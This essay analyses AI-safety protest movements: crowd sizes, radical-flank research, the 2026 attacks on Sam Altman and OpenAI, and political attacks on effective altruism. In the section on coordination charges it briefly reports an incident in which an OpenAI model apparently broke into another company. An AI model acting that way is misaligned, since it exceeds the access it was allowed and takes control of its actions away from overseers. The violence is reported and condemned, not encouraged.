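In other movements, peaceful disruption has sometimes helped moderate groups even when the public disliked it, while violence has tended to reduce support. Protests about AI have mostly been too small to show either effect. The largest so far drew at most about 1,000 people.

### What the protest groups will and won't do

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. It organises marches, trains volunteers and lobbies politicians, and it wants an international agency to decide when companies may build more powerful systems. Its British branch spends about £100,000 a year. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed the branch's open letter to Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the government's AI Security Institute a chance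 to test it. Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, points out that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later. This may be PauseAI's clearest result, although Google could have planned it anyway.

Stop AI practises non-violent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police have arrested several of them. Its demands also go further than PauseAI's. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)* (2025) quotes its call for the US government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban the development of human-level AI.

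Stop the AI Race asks for much less. It wants the head of each leading company to promise to pause if all the others do. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, was one of a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India who went on hunger strike in September 2025. He fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. He told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore, and that campaigners put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying".

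No company paused because of the hunger strikes. By the following February, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause in principle, according to a PauseAI press release (2026). That is close to what Trazzi's group wants, but DeepMind gave up as little by saying so as OpenAI did with its November 2026 proposal.

### How many people march

PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, was two people outside DeepMind, and its largest by mid-2025 drew fewer than 50. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes a PauseAI leader telling the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

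Miller puts that crowd at around 300, split evenly between the two groups. A volunteer who was there wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). Miller's figure is much more likely, because organisers rarely underestimate their own crowds.

Counts also differ for PauseAI's march to Downing Street on November 21, 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports around 1,000 people and says PauseAI called it its largest rally yet. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported only "hundreds" in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. A crowd of 800 or 900 would fit both descriptions. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people to Downing Street, with data centres among their complaints.

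Turnout at AI protests in San Francisco has risen and fallen. Stop the AI Race drew at most a couple of hundred people in March 2026. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds marched on the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. But *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports only about two dozen protesters outside a technology conference on September 17, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made the danger of AI front-page news.

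People were much quicker to sign up than to march. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days that month. Even if only 20,000 joined, a November march of 1,000 would equal 5% of them, though many new supporters may live far from London.

Miller says attendance has doubled very roughly every seven months. One of his two scenarios for success has a million people marching in Westminster after a warning shot. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, steady growth at his rate would take

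7 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) ≈ 82 months

which means late 2032. The disputed November count makes a large difference to such projections. If 1,000 people came, attendance had doubled about every five months since February, but if 500 came, the doubling time was about a year. Miller's other scenario needs far fewer people. He imagines 20 volunteers in each constituency who email their MP and turn up together to meetings, which would take 13,000 people across Britain's 650 seats.

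### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's most confrontational members have on its moderate ones. A group that writes to ministers looks reasonable next to people who sit down on a motorway. The blockade also gets the subject into the news, where the moderates can talk about it. But the public may decide that everyone in the movement is a crank. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s, after finding that moderate American civil rights organisations had received more outside money as radical ones became prominent.

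Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and about another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same whatever tactics the other group used, but participants supported the moderates more if those tactics included things like destroying property. They also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

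Radical demands had no such effect in these experiments. PauseAI and MIRI make a radical demand by legal means, so the findings give little reason to think that their calls for a halt will by themselves make a mild safety law look more reasonable.

When radical groups increase support for moderate ones, they usually lose support themselves. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less after reading that it had used more extreme protest. Someone deciding whether to fund a blockade would therefore want to know whether a more moderate group could benefit.

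Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. The increase is small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other events may have contributed, such as the United Nations climate summit in Egypt, which was in the news that week.

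Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives Insulate Britain as another example. Its members blocked major roads in autumn 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Rogers told Transformer that it had drawn much more attention to insulation and that moderate groups then won real policy changes. Gas prices were also rising steeply that autumn, and the war in Ukraine had pushed heating bills higher still by the time the government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme a year later, so we can't tell how much the protests contributed.

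Whether radicals help moderates depends partly on whether people can tell them apart, which is why Leicht worries about groups that share funders. Let s be the share of the public that sees the two as separate, g the support the moderates gain among those people, and t the support they lose among everyone else. The moderates benefit if

s × g > (1 − s) × t

If support rises 3 points among people who see the moderate and radical groups as separate and falls 6 points among those who don't (both figures are invented), more than two-thirds of the public must see them as separate for the overall effect to be positive. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades before climate protesters began gluing themselves to roads. Few people could name a moderate AI safety group, so a blockade outside OpenAI might be the first they hear of AI safety.

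Nobody seems to have published a similar study of a protest about AI. In a 2025 report on AI, Social Change Lab argues that movements could supply pressure that expert advocacy lacks, but its evidence comes mainly from other causes. Rogers thinks the climate movement can use many different tactics because its members agree on one overall goal, unlike people worried about AI. Social Change Lab also wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, caused by facial recognition software, forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco's ban came in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

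Later research by Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare worried people most and was therefore most likely to cause protest, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*. That is a guess, since people may fear autonomous weapons without marching against them. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, describes experiments to test which messages mobilise people, including a smaller version with about 1,500 participants. It would also be useful to survey people in San Francisco and a similar city before and after a large march, asking what they think of the marchers and of moderate groups.

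### Crops, warheads and slavery

Advocates often cite the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, as Charlie Harrison did in *Go Mobilize?* (2023), because it stopped a technology that large companies wanted to sell. Activists pulled up trial crops, shoppers complained, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. From late 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops. A small number of activists had a large effect. As with AI, a few firms were promoting something that most of the public had not asked for. The activists also had something like a warning shot, because mad cow disease had recently led Europeans to distrust official assurances about food.

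But shoppers gave up nothing by buying ordinary tomato paste, whereas many people would miss their chatbot. American farmers also kept planting GM crops. That didn't matter to Europeans worried about their own food, but a European pause on AI would offer little protection against a dangerous system built in California. Scientific reviews have since found that approved GM foods are no riskier to eat than other foods. The campaign therefore shows that protesters can stop a technology whether or not their fears are correct, which should worry anyone who hopes AI will cure diseases.

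The nuclear freeze campaign's demand was closer to PauseAI's. The campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn freeze measures won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and neither government ever adopted the proposal. Voters liked the policy but voted for candidates on other grounds, much as Americans did with AI in the 2026 midterms. Historians still disagree about how far the movement pushed Reagan towards the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

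Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear warheads and could count each other's missile silos by satellite. AI developers are private companies with customers and investors, and satellites can't show what a data centre is being used to train. Campaigners answer that a few firms make almost all advanced AI chips, so governments could control the supply. Controlling the supply would help enforce an agreement, but it wouldn't make the companies or their investors more willing to accept one.

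Joseph Miller prefers the example of British abolitionists. He told Transformer that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to end, yet campaigners changed the public's mind very quickly. He is right about the speed. In 1792, five years after the campaigners formed their committee, Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 names, and hundreds of thousands of people were boycotting slave-grown sugar. But the ban on the slave trade took another fifteen years, partly because the French Revolution had made politicians afraid of popular movements.

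Abolitionists could also show people the harm. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, described it in a bestselling autobiography, while AI campaigners have no one who can describe extinction from experience. Britain could ban its own ships from the trade and later use its navy against other countries' ships, while no single country controls AI. The most radical opponents of slavery were the enslaved people who rebelled. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last, and it passed the abolition act two years later. The violent flank probably helped in this case, but the rebels were resisting people who held them captive, so their revolt is not a precedent for attacking an executive at home.

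### The lockdown and the firebomb

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a senior member of Stop AI reportedly made a threat. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member that week and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies about him. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. No attack on the offices followed.

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him at the headquarters and charged him with both attacks. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

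*If I am going to advocate for others to kill* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that police found a man with kerosene and a document that threatened Altman and discussed AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say the man travelled to California to kill Altman, and charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard.

His public defender said that he was autistic and in the middle of a mental health crisis, and that prosecutors had charged him too harshly, according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May, according to The Washington Times (2026), so no court had yet tested the prosecutors' account. That account and the defence's could both be largely true. If he wrote the document, he was worried about extinction, but we can't tell from that whether he would have become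 violent over something else without that fear. Within two days of the firebombing, police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection to the firebombing suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, and none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to tone down both their language and their tactics.

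Some people outside the field were delighted by the attack. Transformer found Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about it or asked how to pay the suspect's bail. It compared them to the admirers of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. These comments show that some people approved, but not how common approval was, because people who were appalled had less reason to post a joke.

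Neither event had a visible effect on national opinion. In June, Pew's measure of concern about AI was about the same as in 2023. The federal order on AI that month dealt with hacking, and nothing in it suggests it was a response to the firebombing. The July march in San Francisco still drew hundreds of people.

A series of attacks could be far more damaging. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of 1960s American protests by the political scientist Omar Wasow, found that peaceful Black-led protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Those riots affected over a hundred cities, so one burnt gate is hardly comparable, but the shift towards the Republicans is still a reason for caution in any movement that needs majority support.

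### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may see burning down its headquarters as the lesser evil. Transformer suggested that the April attack was a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement through which people could act on their fear. Even if that belief is true, it does not justify violence. Campaigners want a worldwide agreement because any of several companies could build the dangerous system. Killing one executive would not stop the other companies and would discredit the people asking for the agreement, but someone in a crisis may not reason that far.

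Transformer also offers the main counterevidence. Climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades, but attacks on oil executives have not become more common as the movement has grown. The comparison is imperfect, because some AI campaigners expect disaster within a few years and blame a handful of famous men, which could make an attack seem more urgent and more useful.

Violence must be a very rare response, since about a quarter of American voters call extinction from AI likely and hardly any have hurt anyone. But a message that moved only one listener in ten million to violence would still produce ten attackers if it reached 100 million people. Campaigners can't screen their audience, but they can avoid language that invites attacks, and say plainly and often that violence would make a pause less likely.

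Those who favour organised politics argue that it gives angry people something lawful to do. The two cases only partly support this. The Texan had found PauseAI's chat server two years before the April attack, and the man in the November scare belonged to Stop AI, a group committed to non-violence. But posting messages is very different from planning a march with other people, and membership made a practical difference in November, when other members of Stop AI noticed the man's behaviour and called the police. Nobody appears to have done that before the April attack.

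## How has the choice affected the influence of effective altruism?

Effective altruists have lost standing with US government leaders, even as many people have come to worry about the danger they warned about. Some people in AI safety blame the years when the movement said little publicly, and outsiders first heard of it through scandals and critical reporting. Others blame the recent publicity, which gave powerful opponents a reason to attack the movement.

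### What quiet work won

The inside game's main gains in government came in 2023 and 2024. Transformer also describes one inside the AI companies, where safety researchers persuaded their employers to set aside a significant amount of computing power for alignment research. Some of these gains have lasted better than others:

| Gain | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Transparency rules in the US executive order | President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 |
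| Britain's AI Security Institute | It still tests models, and other countries have set up similar institutes |
| Testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act | Rules for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, but the EU has moved to weaken and delay other parts |
| Computing power for alignment research | Each company can take it back whenever it likes |

The British institute survived a change of government in 2024, although few voters could have named it. A new president cancelled the American order, as he had promised. A policy won quietly can therefore last if the next government agrees with it or doesn't mind it, but it has little protection against a government that opposes it.

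The gains inside companies are the hardest to value. Some people told Transformer's reporter that companies could use their safety staff for "safetywashing", or looking responsible while building more powerful models as fast as before.

### How Washington learned who was paying

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Two months later, it reported that staff at RAND, a think tank that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Horizon said it didn't use its fellowships to push particular policies, and Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website. But many people in Washington learned about this influence on the order, the biggest American success of working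 directly with policymakers, from a news story about a billionaire's funding.

Transformer argues that this kind of closed-door work made people on all sides distrust the field. It quotes a former Biden official who said that people in Silicon Valley consider effective altruists nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts had named insularity as one of the field's biggest mistakes.

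Talking more would not have solved the whole problem, because effective altruists had helped AI companies as well as warning about them. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Explaining such a grant in an interview would not make it look less strange. One of those experts, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, outsiders might think something had gone wrong. Richard Ngo, another of the experts, said that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as seeking power.

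The collapse of FTX is also a poor example of the harm done by avoiding publicity. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was the movement's best-known donor and often talked about it in interviews. By 2022 the movement's leaders were seeking attention too, and William MacAskill was promoting a bestselling book about future generations. The movement might have suffered less from the collapse if it had had more well-known representatives, but it would have suffered even less if it had been obscure.

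### How many people have heard of it

Hardly any Americans know what effective altruism is. YouGov reported that 22% of a sample of 1,000 were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* explains why the true figure must be far lower. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks. Many people seem to recognise the two words and assume they know the phrase.

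Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers then asked people who thought they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. By that test, 1–2% knew what it was.

In the same survey, 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% had heard of FTX, so at most about one in ten of the people who knew his name could have known what effective altruism was. Most people don't know the movement at all, whether through FTX or otherwise.

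FTX may have done more damage among the few people who know about effective altruism. Of those who could explain effective altruism, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, though. For example, people who had heard of FTX may read more critical news.

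Opinion seems to have improved since *Pulse 2024*, the previous survey in the series, in which 51% of people who clearly knew the movement viewed it positively and 38% negatively. But 1% of 5,600 people is only 56, so the change could easily be due to chance.

Awareness of effective altruism was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, people with higher incomes and graduates of elite universities. Many officials, journalists and AI engineers come from these groups. A movement can therefore lose a lot of influence by having a bad reputation among 2% of the population, if that 2% includes the people whose support it needs.

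The researchers also showed a short description of effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. This suggests that the movement could make a good first impression if it reached people before its critics did. But Rethink Priorities has roots in the movement, its description was friendly, and respondents saw no rebuttal. Democrats were also more positive than Republicans (67% to 50%), and Republicans' opinion had fallen more than most since the previous survey. The survey took place more than a year before the Trump administration's campaign against the movement.

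### The attacks of 2026

The Trump administration's pro-AI campaign began in mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several heads of AI companies called for slower development. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks said groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

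The next week a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement's network. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House, although later coverage described it as a White House memo.

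An earlier survey supports the memo's choice of examples. Rethink Priorities had asked roughly 1,400 Americans how much they would like a movement devoted to each of eight causes. The welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp and the welfare of digital minds were among the least popular, even when the researchers described them in moderate terms. An AI safety group that accepts the effective altruist label therefore also risks having to defend those causes.

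The movement's membership, which media training could not have changed, also made it an easy target for a Republican administration. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70% of members were on the left. They were also mostly white, male and highly educated, with an average age of 32.

Publicity gave Trump's allies a motive for the attack, since they wanted to discredit people calling for a slowdown. But much of their evidence came from the quiet years, when the movement's donors and members formed their ties to AI companies. Some of the hostility is also older. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that months earlier, the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of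 trying to strong-arm the military, alluding to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models. A quieter movement would probably have met less hostility, but it would still have had enemies once its members had power over something the administration wanted.

The attack doesn't seem to have made people less afraid of AI. Forlini suggests that anti-AI feeling has grown since the attack began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but a single poll can't show growth. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely moved between March and September, from 55% to 53%. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

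### Critics on the left, and the movement's reply

Left-wing critics describe almost the opposite movement. In the *New Republic* article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous, though his investment in an AI company gave him an interest in the argument.

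The administration attacks effective altruists as left-wing activists who want to regulate industry, while Gyauch-Lewis attacks the movement as an excuse for billionaires. Both criticisms have some factual basis, because most members lean left and much of the money comes from technology fortunes. The movement therefore can't satisfy both sets of critics by changing its message. If it stressed its members' sympathy for regulation, it would confirm the right's suspicions, and the left would still object to its donors.

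In November, the movement's leaders said they wanted to explain themselves better. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says the scrutiny is a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". The fidelity model, by contrast, favoured small audiences and long conversations. Robinson accepts the earlier view that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand, but he now sees this as a reason to explain more.

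He also said it would be wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development had received much more money for many years. This funding pattern may change, because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is growing quickly.

The movement still has no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks this is good, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a spokesperson also makes it easier for a famous donor or a hostile memo to shape how the public sees the movement.

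### The charge of coordination

On October 29, 2026, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for an AI slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on July 21. Two days later, members of Congress from both parties introduced AI safety bills. On July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, asked the government to slow down automated AI development. The letter credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support.

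Wang connects these events through people's careers, donations and funders. The connections are mostly real, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Who | What Wang documents | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley, Guidelight | Joined the movement's online forum in 2015, spoke at its conference in 2016, and worked at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | Someone worried about AI might take all of these steps without anyone directing him |
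| Steven Adler, Guidelight | Gave to a political committee funded mainly by a group that Anthropic supports | He and Anthropic may simply favour the same candidates |
| Encode AI | Lists funders with ties to the movement | A grant doesn't show who proposed the letter |
| Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bills | Anthropic ranks second and first among the sources of their campaign money | Such rankings include employees' personal gifts, and the incident alarmed both parties |

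Wang also mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. That fund closed in 2022, two years before Hedley worked at Longview, so the payment is evidence only of where Longview's money came from.

Links like these are weak evidence because the field is so small. Suppose, as a simplification, that 70% of groups have some tie to the movement, which matches Coefficient Giving's share of the field's money in 2025. If two groups with nothing to do with each other organised a letter, the chance that at least one had such a tie would be

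1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

A reporter would then find a link nine times in ten even without coordination. Even if groups that coordinated always had a link, finding one would multiply the odds of coordination by only about 1.1. Emails in which the groups agreed on the timing of the letter and the bills would be much stronger evidence, as would a grant for that specific purpose.

Some planning took place. Collecting 1,300 signatures in a week requires organisers, and a bill that appears two days after an incident was probably already in draft. Some people in AI safety openly recommend preparing this way for a warning shot. Congressional staff and campaign groups in every field do the same. Effective altruists could hardly have planned for OpenAI's model to break into another company.

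Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, told AFP that effective altruism is a "values-based movement" whose members interpret those values differently. Those differences make central command less likely. But a funder that provides most of a field's money can influence many groups without giving orders, because people who want grants know what it likes. Critics are right to ask about that influence, even if they exaggerate how much of it is planned.

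Planning a campaign together is astroturfing only if the organisers hide the coordination, and *Pacing the Frontier* named the groups that had helped. The stronger allegation of concealment concerns Coxon and his publicist, but it relies on anonymous sources.

### Whether AI risk has become a party issue

The attacks on effective altruism by Trump's officials in September may have started to divide voters, since the gap between the parties over the speed of AI development seems to have widened between May and late September. But Trump was also opposing a slowdown at the time, and Republicans were far more likely to have heard his view than to know who effective altruists are.

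Voters haven't yet divided along party lines on AI as they have on climate change. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each group chose neither party. Labow reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats differ more over what they would give up for that control, with Republicans caring more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment.

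Politicians may divide over AI rules before voters do. Some of the people Forlini describes fear that attacks on effective altruism will break up an emerging agreement between the parties on those rules. A Republican senator who privately worries about AI might hesitate to support a bill if the White House calls its supporters a cult. That lost support would show up in the vote on the bill, but not in opinion polls.

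### Does the name change support for a policy?

Rethink Priorities has come closest to measuring the effect of the movement's name. It showed about 1,200 British adults the names and descriptions of several ideas and asked how much they liked each one. "AI safety" scored slightly higher than "effective altruism", and "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, scored far lower than both. "Effective giving" did not beat "AI safety", though users of a prediction market had put the chance that it would at 72%.

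Liking an idea is different from supporting a law, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether naming the movement changes support for the same AI policy. Researchers could easily run one by describing a law, such as compulsory outside testing of the largest models, and randomly varying whether they attribute it to AI safety researchers, an effective altruist group or nobody. If 70% supported the law when no sponsor was named, the researchers would need about 1,400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop, and more to compare the parties.

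The name alone would probably make little difference, because so few people recognise it. In another Rethink Priorities study, people shown only unfamiliar terms mostly gave neutral answers. A more realistic experiment would also show some participants the Pentagon's slogan or the line about shrimp, because many voters would now encounter the name in that context. Adding this text might produce a larger effect on Republicans, and perhaps the opposite effect on Democrats who dislike Trump.

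### Distance or disclosure

Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the movement's terminology, and her brother Dario has also said he isn't a member. The memo's author nevertheless described the company's ties to the movement as "the Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped found what is now Coefficient Giving and works at Anthropic. *Time* had already found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

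The Amodeis may be sincere when they say they are not effective altruists. A person can think AI is dangerous, and even marry an effective altruist, without sharing the movement's philosophy. But the critics are mostly asking about money and relationships, not beliefs. A safety group whose staff don't hold the movement's views can reasonably reject the label. If it also gets most of its budget from the movement's largest funder, it should disclose that in the same statement.

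Groups that publish their donors make such articles easier to write. Wang took part of his evidence from Encode's own list of supporters and from the transparency page of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Hedley advises. But hiding donors is worse if someone is likely to find out. If a tie does three times as much damage when a reporter exposes it as when the group discloses it, disclosure is better whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Reporters and opponents now search tax filings, old forum accounts and campaign donations, so the chance is surely higher than that for any group with influence.

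A useful disclosure would name an organisation's largest donors and the share of the budget each provides. Open letters should list who drafted them and who collected the signatures, and experts who testify to lawmakers should say who pays their salaries. These disclosures need not include staff members' views on animal welfare or apologies for old conference talks.

Financial interests in AI companies deserve the most prominence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, while in the 2025 survey hardly anyone knew enough about effective altruism to distrust it. Many voters would therefore care more that Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic than that he is an effective altruist.

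A group that fully discloses its funding still depends on its main donor, and critics can still say that he chose which groups would exist. Raising money from people outside the movement would counter that criticism better than any statement. The administration would find it much harder to dismiss a conservative-funded AI safety group as a front for effective altruism.
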